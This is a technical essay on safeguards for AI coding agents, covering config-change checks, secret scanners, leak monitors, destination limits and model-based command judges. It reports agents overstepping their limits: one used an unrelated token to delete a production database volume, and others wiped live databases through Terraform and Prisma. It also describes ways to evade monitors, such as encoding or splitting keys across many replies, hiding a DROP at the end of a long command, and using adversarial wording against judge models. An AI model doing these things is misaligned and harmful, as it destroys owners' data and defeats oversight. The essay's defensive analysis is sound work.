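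Suppose someone edits the settings of the shop's agent, and the commit message mentions only a longer timeout:

| Setting | Before | After | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| `model_api` | `api.anthropic.com` | `api.fast-relay.example` | refuse: host not on the allowlist |
| `database_host` | `db.shop.example` | `db.shop.example` | no change |
| `tool_servers` | `orders-db` | `orders-db`, `format-helper` | hold: new tool server |
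| `confirm_writes` | `true` | `false` | hold: confirmation disabled |
| `timeout_seconds` | `30` | `60` | allow |

The rule for hosts extracts the host from the address and checks for an exact match on a list of approved hosts. Searching the address for an approved name would be weaker, because an unapproved host's name can contain an approved one. The rule for tool servers holds every addition for review, since a new server brings its own code and access. The reviewer should check the command that starts the server as well as its name. The rule for confirmations holds any change that makes the agent ask for confirmation less often. In this edit, disabling confirmation makes the new tool server more dangerous, because the server could write to the database without anyone's approval. A separate rule for hooks should hold any setting whose value is a command.

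A freshly downloaded project, as in the Claude Code flaw, has no earlier version to compare with, so the comparison needs another baseline, such as the program's defaults or a standard file that the company maintains. It also has to cover the settings that will actually apply, because a value in one file or in the environment can override the same setting in another file. The comparison has to finish before the program loads anything, because a check that started with the agent would have been too late to prevent the theft of the key.

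The agent itself should have no write access to the baseline or the host list, or it could approve its own edit.

False alarms are a smaller problem with configuration changes than with SQL. An agent may send thousands of queries in a day, but hosts and tool servers change rarely, so a person has time to read every flagged edit. Reviewers often don't read them all, however, and Donenfeld and Vanunu observe that developers treat configuration files as metadata and seldom examine them as closely as code.

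### Recognising a secret

To stop an agent from reading secrets out of configuration, a screen has to detect them. The crudest method is a list of sensitive paths. AEGIS has patterns for 14 of them, and Yuan and colleagues list `.env`, the system's password files, and the folders that hold SSH keys and cloud credentials. The main advantage of a path list is that it works before the agent has read anything, but it only covers calls that name the file. It misses a script that loads `.env` and prints its settings, because the call names the script and not `.env`. It also misses a password copied into a database table, which has no file path.

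Many services issue keys with a recognisable prefix followed by a set number of characters, and scanners search for those formats. The scanner described in *SecretSifter* (2026) has 134 rules for them, plus 52 for keys that are recognisable only when the service's name appears nearby. It also looks for connection strings, where the punctuation around the password shows where it is.

A detection pattern can easily be slightly wrong even when the secret's format is well defined. In *Boundary-Mutation Testing for Pattern-Based Secret Detection*, Mishra (2026) generated keys from scanners' own rules and changed only the surrounding text or the last character. Five rules in her own scanner ended in `\b`, which does not match between a hyphen and a quotation mark because neither counts as part of a word. Keys for the email service SendGrid have a fixed length and can end in any of 64 characters,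 including a hyphen, so the scanner silently missed about one key in 64.

Gitleaks, a widely used scanner, had a different fault. It missed six of the nine key types it covers when the key was followed by a comma, a closing bracket or an ampersand. Ampersands separate the values in a web address, so the fault affects keys in the middle of a web request, which is a likely way for an agent to send one. Both projects' own tests had passed because every sample key sat in the usual place. Mishra's first repair of the hyphen fault fixed the affected keys but broke two rules for keys followed by a hyphen, which she discovered only by testing the repair.

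A third scanner, TruffleHog, handled all the surrounding characters correctly but covered fewer kinds of key. It reported every AWS access key that appeared next to its matching secret, but none that appeared alone. This suits source code, where the two usually appear together, better than tool calls, where an agent may send only one of them.

On real credentials, the scanners differ mainly in whether they raise false alarms or miss credentials. *Secrets That Survive Everything* (2026) tested several on 194 credentials exposed by live web applications. One scanner, SecretFinder, raised 1,402 false alarms. Another, Titus, was correct in 78.4% of its alarms but found only 40 of the 194 credentials (20.6%).

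After pattern matching, a language model can separate real secrets from look-alikes. In *Secret Breach Detection in Source Code with Large Language Models* (2025), a small fine-tuned model achieved an F1 score, which combines misses and false alarms, of 0.985 out of 1. Half of the 3,000 test strings were secrets, a far higher share than in real code. All the strings had already matched a pattern, so the test did not measure whether the model could find secrets that the patterns missed.

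### Entropy

Some secrets have no known format. Scanners then fall back on entropy, a measure of how varied a string's characters are. If *p(c)* is the share of the string made up of the character *c*, the entropy in bits per character is:

H = −Σ p(c) · log₂ p(c)

In "password", the letter s makes up 2/8 of the characters, and six other letters make up 1/8 each. An s contributes log₂ 4 = 2 bits and each of the others log₂ 8 = 3, weighted by their shares:

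H = (2/8 × 2) + 6 × (1/8 × 3) = 0.5 + 2.25 = 2.75

For a string of 32 different characters, each character's share is 1/32 and H is log₂ 32 = 5. SecretSifter's default threshold is 3.5, so this string would count as suspicious and "password" would not.

The threshold misses short passwords, however random they are. A string of *n* characters can't exceed log₂ *n* bits, so an eight-character password has at most 3. A string needs at least 12 characters to reach 3.5, and many database passwords are shorter than that.

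Some real key formats also have low entropy. In a sample from its documentation, Gitleaks reports an entropy of 2.61 for the secret `cafebabe:deadbeef`, which is lower than the entropy of the word "password". The scanner found the secret through a rule for the specific product that uses it.

Entropy also ignores the order of the characters. The alphabet followed by the digits 0 to 5 scores the full 5 bits, even though it is predictable. One false alarm in Mishra's test was a similar string, a line of code listing the characters permitted in web addresses. Identifiers and checksums also cause false alarms, because they are long and random by design but usually not secret. Entropy therefore works best as a supporting signal, for instance when a random-looking value appears next to the word "token".

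### Encoded and split secrets

All these methods examine characters, so they can miss a secret that has been encoded. Base64, for example, removes the prefix that a format rule looks for, yet the recipient can easily restore the key. A screen can decode common encodings and search again, which is worth doing to catch careless leaks, but a model can be told to use any reversible scheme, including a new one. Mishra did not test encodings and expects them to conceal further faults.

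An encoded key usually still looks random, so an entropy check may catch it. Splitting the key defeats that check too, because a four-character piece has at most 2 bits of entropy per character and a single character has none. If an agent puts one character of a key into each of forty ticket replies, no single reply contains anything to match, but someone who collects all forty can reassemble the key.

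Chauhan and Revankar (2026), in *Caught in the Act(ivation)*, built 50 artificial 20-turn conversations that leak a credential gradually, with four to eight turns each revealing a little of it. A search for the secret's text caught none of the 50 conversations, and a safety model that judged each turn separately caught 12%.

Chauhan and Revankar's own monitor caught 90% of the leaking conversations, on average at the ninth turn, and blocked no harmless ones. It estimates how many bits about the secret each answer reveals and blocks the conversation when the total reaches 10. The estimate for one turn can't exceed about 4.1 bits, so the monitor can't act before the third turn. The conversations it missed mostly leaked in their early turns and ended before the total reached the limit. The researchers call these results preliminary. The monitor checks only the agent's written answers, so it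 can't detect secrets inside tool-call arguments. This is a serious gap for an agent that writes SQL, and the researchers recommend extending the method to cover those arguments.

### Limits on destinations

Limiting where the agent's machine can connect avoids the need to recognize secrets. The operator lists the hosts that the machine may contact, and a firewall or proxy refuses all other connections. The decision depends only on the destination, so a connection to an unlisted host is refused whether it would carry a key, an encoded key or one fortieth of a key. The list for the shop's agent might contain the database and the model's API. Such a list would have blocked the redirected requests in the Claude Code flaw, even on an unpatched version.

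Approving commands by name is a weak safeguard because the same program may be harmless with some inputs and contact any host with others. GitHub Advisory Database's *Claude Code's Permissive Default Allowlist Enables Unauthorized File Read and Network Exfiltration* (2025) describes an earlier flaw, rated 7.1 out of 10 for severity, in which Claude Code's list of "safe" commands was too broad. The list allowed commands to read a file and send its contents over the network without a confirmation prompt.

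Destination limits don't stop an agent from leaking data through an approved host if outsiders can read anything there. In the Supabase demonstration, the attacker read the tokens on the ordinary ticket page, so the data never had to go to a new destination. A large code-hosting site poses a similar risk because anyone can open an account on it. Looking up a host's name can also leak a few characters to an outsider, even if the firewall blocks the connection that follows, so the proxy should do the lookups itself and only for approved names. The project's settings file must not be able to add hosts to the approved list, because an attacker who can edit the file could then add any host.

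### Decoy credentials

A decoy credential, or honeytoken, is a fake key that nobody has a legitimate reason to use. As *PHANTOM* (2026) explains, any use of one is a clear sign of misuse, even if the theft itself went unnoticed. Encoding the stolen key doesn't prevent this detection, because the thief has to decode it before trying it.

Had the password in the database study been a decoy with no permissions, all 24 uses would have raised an alarm and changed nothing.

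Decoys are less certain when real credentials lie beside them. Chauhan and Revankar give a simple model. If an agent can see *m* real credentials and *k* decoys, an attacker takes one at random, and the detector misses a leaked decoy with probability β, then:

P(detection) = k / (m + k) × (1 − β)

With one real key, three decoys and a miss rate of 1%, the probability is 3/4 × 0.99, or about 74%. The formula holds only if the attacker can't tell the keys apart. If a comment or a working configuration file shows which key the program uses, the probability can fall to almost zero. Attackers can also recognize decoys made from a template. PHANTOM gives the example of an AWS credential with the default region and a generic user name, whereas a company's real credentials would reflect its own projects and naming habits.

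Searching an agent's answers for a decoy's text is a weaker use of the same idea, because encoding can again hide the text. In Chauhan and Revankar's tests, this search caught 30% of single-message attacks with no false alarms, and 6% of the 50 slow leaks. An alarm that goes off when someone uses the decoy avoids this problem, but it comes after the theft, and by then the owner has to replace every real key that the agent could read.

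## Deletions that a SQL check would not have seen

An agent that finds a key can also use it to delete data, possibly without any SQL. In April 2026, a coding agent used a single request to a hosting provider to delete the production database of PocketOS, which makes booking and vehicle software for car rental companies. Agents wiped two other live databases that year, one through Terraform and one through a command that compares database designs. In all three cases, a screen on the agent's SQL tools would have had no statement to examine.

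### A token for domain names

PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, gives the fullest account of the first incident. The agent was Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and it was working in staging, a separate environment for testing. It ran into a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a volume, the virtual disk that holds a database's files. PocketOS's volumes were at Railway, a hosting company. The agent searched for a Railway token, found one in a file unrelated to its task, and used it to send this instruction to Railway's API:

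```
mutation { volumeDelete(volumeId: "3d2c42fb-...") }
```

Nine seconds later the production volume was gone, and so were the backups that Railway listed for it.

Crane had created the token to add and remove domain names. He writes that he didn't know it could delete volumes, and that every Railway token has full rights. Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab contradicts the second point in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, writing that a token can be limited to one workspace, project or environment, but that this one covered the whole account. He concedes that the steps for creating a token didn't make the choice obvious. A token limited to staging would have prevented the deletion. But these limits mostly control where a token works, not what it can do there, so a token for managing production domains could presumably still delete a production volume.

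The agent later wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. Like the explanation from Replit's agent, this was generated after the event, in response to a prompt. It is at least consistent with the deletion request, which identifies the volume by a string of letters and digits that doesn't show the environment.

Accounts disagree on the date and the loss. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) lists the incident under 27 April and reports a 30-hour outage with significant data loss. But Crane wrote on 25 April that the deletion had happened the previous afternoon, and Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* also gives 24 April. The 30-hour figure probably comes from Crane's post, which gives it as the time since the deletion. By the time he posted, he had restored service from a three-month-old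 backup and was helping customers rebuild later bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

On 27 April Crane announced that Railway had recovered the deleted data, in a post that Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reproduces. This supersedes the report in Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously* that the last few months of data could not be fully recovered. Abdelwahab writes that the customer has all of the data back, but this claim is Railway's, and Crane's post doesn't say whether anything was missing. The data probably came from the "disaster backups" that Railway keeps at another site in case of hardware failure.

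### The old state file at DataTalks.Club

Two months earlier, on 26 February, Claude Code deleted the course platform of DataTalks.Club, which teaches data engineering. Its founder, Alexey Grigorev (alexeyondata), describes the incident in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*. He wanted to put a new website on AWS and added it to the Terraform setup that already ran the course platform to save $5 to $10 a month, although the agent had advised him to keep the two separate.

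Terraform records the resources it manages in a state file, and Grigorev had left that file on his old computer. Without it, Terraform treated the whole platform as missing and began to build it again. He noticed the long list of new resources, stopped the process and asked the agent to delete only the duplicates. Meanwhile he copied the Terraform folder from the old computer so that the agent could compare the new resources with the original ones.

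The agent unpacked the folder, which replaced the new state file with the old one. Then it said it would run `terraform destroy`, because removing the duplicates through Terraform would be "cleaner and simpler" than deleting them one by one. Grigorev found that logical and let it continue. Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?* points out that he covers Terraform in his own courses, so inexperience is unlikely to explain his decision.

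`terraform destroy` takes its targets from the state file. Because that file had been swapped, the command removed the real database, network, load balancers and servers, together with the automated snapshots, instead of the duplicates. Fortune (2026) gives the root cause as a setup mistake on a new laptop that confused the tool about what was real. That mistake explains the duplicates, but Terraform deleted production because its state file again described production accurately by the time of the deletion.

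AWS support found a snapshot that Grigorev could not see in his own console, and restored it about 24 hours after the deletion. One table had 1,943,200 rows. To get a quick answer, he had upgraded to a support plan that adds about 10% to his bill.

He has since turned on deletion protection, both in Terraform and in AWS, so someone has to disable it before deleting the database. He keeps extra backups that Terraform does not manage, and every night a script restores the latest backup to a new database and runs a query on it. The state file is now in shared storage. He no longer lets the agent run any Terraform commands.

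### A comparison that starts by emptying a database

The third deletion involved Prisma, the database tool behind the push commands described earlier. Developers who use Prisma keep a folder of migrations, which are SQL files that change the database's structure step by step. To work out what structure the files produce, Prisma replays them in a second, temporary database. Prisma's *About the shadow database* explains that Prisma normally creates and deletes this shadow database itself. Some hosting providers don't allow that, so the developer has to supply a connection string for a shadow database. Prisma then resets the database at that address before each replay, and Madden notes that it does so without a prompt.

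In July 2026 a developer gave Claude Opus 5 direct access to the live Supabase database of a personal website. Antipov (2026) reports in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame") that the agent ran `prisma migrate diff` with the live database as the shadow database. Prisma emptied the database and began to rebuild its structure from an outdated migrations folder. The reset affected all 22 tables. Two of them, `BlogPost` and `ApiKey`, disappeared because the old migrations didn't include them. The site lost its users, its reviews and nearly 130 entries about software tools.

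The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026) dates the event to 28 July and says the developer later recovered or rebuilt most of the content. One report in its collection puts the event in early August, which can't be right because Antipov and Madden both described it on 30 July.

People make this mistake without an agent too. In *Production Postgres tables missing after Prisma shadow DB command*, Railway customer bushmasterhtps (2026) reports losing about nine months of records in May after someone ran `prisma migrate diff` with `$DATABASE_URL` as the shadow database address. That variable held the production database's address.

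Two more Railway customers reported the same error, and neither mentions an agent. In *Production database dropped by shadow-database-url mistake*, azarapersi reports that the database had no tables left. In *Production PostgreSQL data wiped*, yousefnijim (2026) reports that all 37 tables were still there after the error on 17 July, with the right structure but no rows. Monitoring that only checks whether the tables exist would have reported the second database as healthy.

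### What each screen would have received

The table compares three places for a screen: the agent's SQL tool, its shell, and the hosting provider's API.

| | PocketOS | DataTalks.Club | Supabase project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operation | `volumeDelete` with a volume's ID | `terraform destroy` | `prisma migrate diff` with the live database as shadow |
| SQL tool | nothing | nothing | nothing |
| Shell | a web request with `volumeDelete` in its body | the word `destroy` and no target | a comparison command and a connection string |
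| Provider's API | the deletion, the volume and the token | separate requests to delete each resource | nothing, because Prisma connects straight to the database |
| What limited the loss | a copy held by Railway | a snapshot held by AWS | backups and data kept elsewhere |

At PocketOS, a shell screen would have had to inspect the contents of the web request. Railway's API uses GraphQL, in which reads and deletions usually go to the same address by the same method, so neither the address nor the method reveals a deletion. Text patterns can easily miss the operation too. For example, `\bdelete\b` doesn't match `volumeDelete`, even ignoring capitals, because there is no word boundary before `Delete`. A GraphQL parser would return the operation's name and arguments, much as a SQL parser does, and the screen could compare the name with an allowlist. Railway was in the best position to screen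 the request because it could look up the volume's environment.

A screen can easily match the Terraform command. But Grigorev was watching the agent and had read its reason for the command, so he would probably have approved a prompt that showed only `terraform destroy`. He needed to see the list of resources to be deleted. Terraform normally prints that list and waits for a "yes", but the agent's command included an option that skips the question. A screen can refuse that option and run `terraform plan -destroy`, which produces the list without deleting anything. If the list contains a database, the screen can hold the command. Each deletion request to AWS came from an authorised account, but deletion protection would have made AWS refuse the request to delete the database.

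In the Supabase case, the value of one option made the command dangerous. A screen that classified commands by name would probably have allowed `migrate diff`, since a comparison sounds like a read. A proxy between Prisma and the database could have caught the generated SQL, and the database engine could have blocked it if the agent's account had lacked permission to drop tables.

Rules for tools like these therefore have to cover more than commands with "delete" or "destroy" in their names.

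- Reset commands return a database to an empty starting point. `prisma migrate reset` is the plainest example, and Madden writes that older versions of Prisma suggested it whenever the database reached a state they couldn't manage.
- Push commands, such as `prisma db push` and `drizzle-kit push --force`, carry the same risk as the one Lemkin's agent ran. In one case Madden cites, a request about a single schema field ended with 87 dropped tables because the `.env` file pointed at production.
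- Some settings mark a target as disposable, and a tool or platform later deletes it without any further command. The shadow database address is one. Another is the preview environment in Prisma Compute, a hosting service in public beta. Prisma (2026) explains that the service deletes a preview environment, including its database, after 48 hours without a push (an upload of new code) unless someone has pinned it. Real data stored there would be lost without anyone issuing a delete command.

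### Finding out which environment a command will reach

Each of these operations is acceptable on some target. Deleting a test volume is routine, and so is resetting a real shadow database. Before it allows one, a screen has to find out what the command will act on:

1. Fill in every variable and setting as the tool itself will, from the same folder and with the same environment files. In the Railway customer's command, `$DATABASE_URL` has to become an actual host and database name.
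2. Collect every target. A Prisma command can have one address for the main database and another for the shadow database.
3. Look up what the identifiers refer to. Railway can match a volume's ID to a project and environment, and Terraform can list the resources that a `destroy` would remove.
4. Compare the results with a list of protected resources that the agent can't edit. If a lookup fails or a target is unknown, hold the command.
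5. Run exactly what was checked. At DataTalks.Club, an approval given before the agent swapped the state files would have covered the duplicates, and the same command would then have deleted production. Terraform can save a plan to a file and later carry out only that plan.

Comparing connection strings as text is unreliable. Prisma warns developers not to use exactly the same value for the main and shadow databases, but two different strings can also lead to the same data, because a hosted database often has both a direct address and one through a connection pool. It is safer for the screen to connect with a read-only account and look at the database itself.

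An operator could add a small table that marks the production database as production, and have the screen refuse to reset any database containing that table. A table marking a shadow database as a shadow wouldn't work, because the first reset would erase it. Instead, the screen can check that the shadow database's tables are empty. yousefnijim's database had about 31 users and 22 businesses and would have failed this check. Some migrations insert rows, such as a list of countries, so the check would occasionally raise a false alarm.

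The check matters less if the agent's credentials work only in a test environment. Grigorev is considering separate AWS accounts for development and production. But separate credentials help only if the agent cannot get hold of the production ones, and PocketOS's agent, while working in staging, found a broader token on the same machine. Railway's MCP server reduces this risk by having the user sign in through a browser and pick the projects the agent may access, with no token left on disk. PocketOS's agent called the API directly, however, and could have done so even with the MCP server installed if the old token was still in the file. Abdelwahab therefore overstates the protection in claiming that the server's fixed set of tools makes it impossible for an agent to "go rogue".

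### Forty-eight hours to undo a deletion

After the PocketOS deletion, Railway also extended its 48-hour delay on deleting volumes to its API and to the volumes' backups. The delay, which gives owners time to change their minds, had previously applied only to deletions made in the dashboard. *Postgress volume lost* (antjanlaban, 2026) describes an earlier case from 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion. A customer with two volumes attached to one database deleted the wrong one through the same API call, and a Railway employee replied that such deletions were immediate and permanent.

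For an API, a delay has advantages over a confirmation step. Deployment scripts call the same operations unattended, so a compulsory confirmation would break them. A delay interrupts nobody and doesn't require the provider to judge whether a request is a mistake. Crane had asked for a confirmation that an agent can't complete by itself, and suggested typing the volume's name or approving the request by text message or email. An agent can type a name as well as a person can, so only the approval, which uses a separate channel, would help.

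The owner still has to notice the deletion in time. Crane contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes. But PocketOS's agent deleted the volume on a Friday afternoon, so a 48-hour window to restore it would have ended on Sunday afternoon. A company that used its database only on weekdays could lose it before anyone returned to work. Railway emails a restoration link when it queues a deletion, which helps if someone reads that inbox at weekends.

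A delay can also confuse whoever requested the deletion. In *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, the customer meirelon received a success message, saw the volume still listed, concluded that the deletion had failed, and repeated the command. Railway had already queued the volume for deletion. An agent could easily draw the same conclusion and look for a more forceful method. The customer suggests that the message mention the waiting period.

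The delay applies when someone deletes a Railway resource, such as a volume or a whole project, but not when a command deletes data inside a database. When Prisma empties a database, the volume remains, so Railway has no deletion to cancel. All three Railway customers who made the shadow database mistake asked for help, and Railway told each of them that it doesn't restore data lost through a user's own actions. It did restore PocketOS's data, although the deletion request in that case also came from the customer's side with a valid token. Customers therefore can't count on the provider's disaster backups, and need their own backups that the agent can't delete.

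Railway's other safeguards mostly protect people who use its dashboard. Changes made there wait until someone reviews and deploys them, and Railway's built-in agent has to submit destructive operations for the same review. Administrators can hide an environment's variables and configuration from other members. They can also stop everyone else from creating public domains and network proxies, but those are the only actions they can disable so far, so this would not have stopped a volume deletion. The chief executive first replied to Crane that the deletion "1000% shouldn't be possible" and that Railway had evals, or automated tests of AI behaviour, for it. The evals that Abdelwahab describes are for Railway's own agent and would not cover another company's agent calling the API directly.

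### Prisma without a reset command

Prisma has gradually made its commands harder to misuse. Madden writes that version 6.5 stopped offering to reset the database, and that version 6.15 refuses the most destructive commands until a person consents, but only when it detects an agent.

Prisma 8 removes the dangerous operations. It has no reset command, and it has no shadow database because it plans a migration by comparing descriptions of the current and intended structures, without connecting to any database. The mistake in the Supabase case would therefore no longer be possible. At the end of July, Madden expected a first release candidate within a week, and the same features were already available in a package called `prisma-next`.

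A developer can still update a database directly with `db update`. If the change would destroy data and nobody is there to answer a prompt, the command stops and lists the operations that would destroy it. Adding `-y` accepts only those operations, whereas the older `--accept-data-loss` flag accepted any data loss the command caused. This limits the damage, but an agent can add `-y` as easily as the older flag, and a dropped column is still lost. Madden argues that emptying the whole database would require first emptying its description in the code, where reviewers would notice. This protects the database only if reviewers see the change before the agent runs the update.

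Prisma 8 also checks that a migration is running on the database it was planned for. Each database stores a marker of its current structure, and each migration specifies the structure it starts from. If the two differ, Prisma does not run the migration. This will often stop a migration when the `.env` file or connection string is wrong. Madden says it always will, but the marker records a version of the structure, not the name of an environment. If staging and production are at the same version, a migration meant for staging will also pass the check on production.

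Every operation in a migration has a label, such as "destructive", so an automated review can hold destructive migrations without parsing any SQL. Prisma Studio, the project's database viewer, shows the same label in the history of past migrations, which helps in working out what happened. A separate check on the application's queries can reject a DELETE or UPDATE with no WHERE clause, much like PlanetScale's rule.

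Madden acknowledges that no tool can stop an agent that holds production credentials from opening its own connection and running any command. For databases it hosts, Prisma plans to address this with a service called the Migration Runner. The agent would request a migration through an API, and the service would take a backup and then run the migration, so the agent would never need the database password. It would still need an API token. To avoid repeating what happened at PocketOS, Prisma would have to limit the requests that token allows and keep the backups where it can't be used to delete them.

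## Models as judges of proposed commands

Any list of dangerous commands needs new entries for every new tool and can easily omit a comparison command that can empty a database. A language model's training covers the documentation of most common tools, so a screen can instead give the model a proposed command and ask whether it would delete anything. This can work for commands that nobody listed, in SQL or any other language. But the model's answer is a prediction, and its errors are harder to anticipate than a parser's.

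### A score for each rule

A general chat model is slow at this job because it writes its answer one token at a time. Decision models, which companies began to sell in September 2026, write no text. The first was Jev, from TypeSafe AI. *Fast Models, Slow Evidence* (2026) explains that a decision model receives a description of a situation and a set of questions with fixed types of answer, such as yes or no, and returns a probability for each possible answer in a single pass.

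In *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents*, Beno (2026) tested these models in a policy engine made by his company, Agent Approve. Each rule in the engine pairs a description of an action with a decision to allow it, block it or ask the user. For every tool call, the engine sends the model the command, the working folder and a few facts about the system, with one question per rule. The engine instructs the model to consider each rule separately, never to obey text inside the command, and to count a deletion as a deletion even if the user has permitted it.

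Suppose the shop's agent proposes `psql shop -c "DELETE FROM orders"`. The rules and default decisions below are from the engine, and the scores are invented:

| Rule | Score | Decision if the rule matches |
|---|---|---|
| Permanently deletes data | 0.97 | block |
| Destructive database statement | 0.95 | block |
| Writes to a production database | 0.45 | ask |
| Sends data to an external host | 0.02 | ask |

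Ordinary code then compares every score with a threshold of 0.5. Two rules match here, and both are set to "block". Because the code makes the decision, an operator can change a rule from "block" to "ask" without retraining or re-prompting the model. If the model's provider returns an error, the engine asks the user.

### Clearer rules, fewer interruptions

Beno used 2,643 synthetic tool calls because his customers' calls are private. The calls were grouped into 106 scenarios, such as cleaning up a code repository. GPT-6 wrote the calls and labelled them against 28 rules, and Claude Opus 5.5 labelled them again without seeing the first labels. Beno sealed 1,108 of the calls as a holdout before running any model. He then tested 22 decision models and two general models, mostly on the 23 rules that block or ask and need no information beyond the call.

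At first each rule was a one-sentence definition. For the second version, Claude Opus 5.5 added examples of what each rule does and doesn't cover. The table gives results for five of the models on the holdout. Recall is the share of hazards that the model detected, counting each rule a call breaks as one hazard.

| Model | Recall, definition only | Recall, with examples | Harmless calls interrupted, definition only | Harmless calls interrupted, with examples |
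|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev 1.14 | 89.3% | 98.2% | 30.6% | 4.8% |
| OpenAI Decisions | 87.0% | 98.5% | 21.8% | 11.5% |
| Microsoft-Decision-1 | 77.0% | 97.5% | 24.2% | 15.5% |
| Clef (Cloudflare) | 74.5% | 96.3% | 11.9% | 2.4% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 69.5% | 92.5% | 11.9% | 16.3% |

The fuller rules raised recall on all 23 models still available for the comparison and reduced interruptions on all but one, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. Changing the threshold could not have done both, because lowering it catches more hazards but also causes more false alarms.

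With definitions alone, interruptions were frequent because the engine checks many rules at once. Jev wrongly matched a rule only 2.49% of the time, but independent errors at that rate across 23 rules would interrupt 1 − 0.9751²³, or 44%, of harmless calls. The measured 30.6% is lower but still far above 2.49%, so a buyer should ask for the rate per command, not per rule. Even at 4.8%, an agent making 200 harmless calls a day would trigger about ten interruptions, and when real hazards are rare, most interruptions would be false alarms.

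The examples improved the models' agreement with a particular policy, but the gain in recall doesn't show that the models got better at recognising danger in general. The examples state boundaries that the labelling models had used but the short definitions left out. Beno acknowledges that some of the earlier misses may have been reasonable readings of a vague rule. The improvement is useful to an operator who has a clear policy and writes it down.

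Beno repeated the comparison on 16 scenarios written after the first results. Jev's recall rose from 84.6% to 95.6%, and its interruptions fell from 15 of 60 harmless calls to 4. The improvement is therefore less likely to be limited to the original scenarios, although the same kind of models wrote and labelled the new ones. Before the tests, people reviewed labels only in the development set. Afterwards, one person checked one model's misses. Beno has a commercial interest in the result, but he has released the data, rules and code so that others can check it.

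### What counts as a deletion

The rule on permanent deletion illustrates how much a one-sentence definition leaves open. These are some of its examples and counterexamples:

| The rule covers | The rule doesn't cover |
|---|---|
| `rm -rf` on any folder, even one of generated files | moving a file to the trash |
| DELETE, TRUNCATE or DROP, with or without WHERE | a dry run that only lists what it would delete |
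| `terraform destroy` and `prisma migrate reset` | replacing a file's contents, which has its own rule |
| cutting a file to zero bytes | a delete command quoted in a note or written into a script |

The test included many hard negatives, harmless calls written to look dangerous. For example, an agent might add "Never run DROP TABLE orders" to a notes file. A pattern that searches for DROP would flag this call, just as xaidr's sensor flagged many passages that only quoted a command. A model can use the rest of the command to classify DROP as text being written to a file.

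That counterexample also leaves a gap, because Beno's engine scores each call separately. An agent could write a script containing `DELETE FROM orders` in one call and run it in the next. The rule excludes the first call, and the second might contain only the script's name.

The rule is very broad in other respects. `DELETE FROM orders WHERE id = 2` matches it, so under the default settings the engine would block this command even if the user wanted the deletion, and the study would count the block as a correct detection. The interruption rate covers only the 252 holdout calls that match none of the 23 rules, so it excludes every wanted deletion, including a developer's routine removal of generated files. A real user would therefore see a higher interruption rate than the reported 4.8%.

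The examples don't work as a list of words to match. When Beno replaced the names of commands, tools and paths with general descriptions, recall on the ten strongest models changed by at most half a point, while six weaker models lost 2 to 10 points. The strong models evidently already knew enough about common commands and needed only the boundaries. But a model can't use that knowledge to judge a company's own script with an uninformative name, or to tell whether a connection string points to production. In the Supabase deletion, a model would have had to work out that the "shadow" address belonged to the live database. One version of Beno's test supplies trusted facts about the project, but his main results don't use it.

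### Commands too long to read

Models accept a limited amount of input, so a simple way to handle a long command is to cut it off. Beno tried this on the 20 holdout calls longer than 16 KiB (about 16,000 characters of plain text), keeping only the first 16 KiB of each. Recall fell by 9 to 39 points for 19 of the 21 models he tested. With the fuller rules, ten models each dropped from 100% to 65.2%, because the hazards they missed were in the text that had been removed.

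Twenty calls are too few for a precise estimate, but the risk is easy to see in SQL. A migration may contain thousands of INSERT statements and then a DROP on its last line. Cutting off the end would remove the DROP, and anyone trying to evade the screen could arrange a command that way. Agent Approve sends oversized calls to a different model, SubQ Snap. For SQL, a parser could also split the migration into statements and send the model only those that aren't plain inserts into known tables. A command too long to screen in full should go to a person, with a warning that the screen read only part of it.

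### What a score of 0.5 means

A threshold of 0.5 seems natural for a probability, but it treats a missed deletion and an unnecessary question as equally bad. Suppose an interruption costs *c*, a missed hazard costs *h*, and the true probability of a hazard is *p*. Interrupting is worthwhile when the expected loss from letting the command run is greater than the expected cost of a needless interruption:

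p · h > (1 − p) · c, which is the same as p > c / (c + h)

If losing the data is 99 times as bad as an interruption, the threshold should be 1 / (1 + 99), or 0.01. The formula works only if the scores are calibrated, so that about one in a hundred commands scored 0.01 is hazardous.

Independent tests find calibration errors of different sizes and directions in models whose vendors advertise calibrated scores. *Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (2026) measured the average gap between models' confidence and their accuracy on decisions that agents make while working. The gap was 6.8 percentage points for Jev. OpenAI's decision model was correct more often than its scores implied. *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models* (2026) concludes that operators need to validate a threshold on their own task, because calibration during training doesn't carry over reliably to new kinds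 of data. An operator could start by labeling a few hundred past commands and counting the false alarms each threshold would have caused. Estimating misses at a threshold as low as 0.01 would take far more data. Beno fixed his threshold at 0.5 before the test and leaves the effect of other thresholds open.

Attackers can also search for wording that lowers a score. Beno's data includes commands with embedded text meant to instruct the model, but he doesn't claim to have tested resistance to a determined attacker. He cites an experiment, JevOut, in which deliberately chosen but ordinary-looking background details turned Jev's correct decisions into errors. Such wording doesn't affect fixed limits, such as an account without permission to delete.

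### Whether the user asked for it

Beno's engine determines what a command does. Claude Code's auto mode also tries to judge whether the user wanted it, which is harder. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a model receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, and blocks actions that go beyond what the user authorised. It could therefore allow `DELETE FROM orders WHERE customer = 'Brandt'` after a request to delete Brandt's order, and block the same statement without its WHERE clause. A parser or database engine cannot compare a statement with the user's request in this way.

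Anthropic removes the agent's explanations from the judging model's input so that the agent can't argue for a bad command. It also removes the results of tool calls, because they may contain planted instructions. Removing these results makes some database commands harder to judge. If the agent looks up Brandt's order and then deletes `id = 2`, the model has no evidence that order 2 is Brandt's.

The check has two stages. A fast yes-or-no answer, biased towards blocking, comes first. If the answer is to block, the model considers the same command again and reasons step by step. Anthropic published its error rates:

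| | Harmless calls blocked (10,000 real calls) | Overeager actions missed (52 real actions) | Exfiltration missed (1,000 synthetic attempts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
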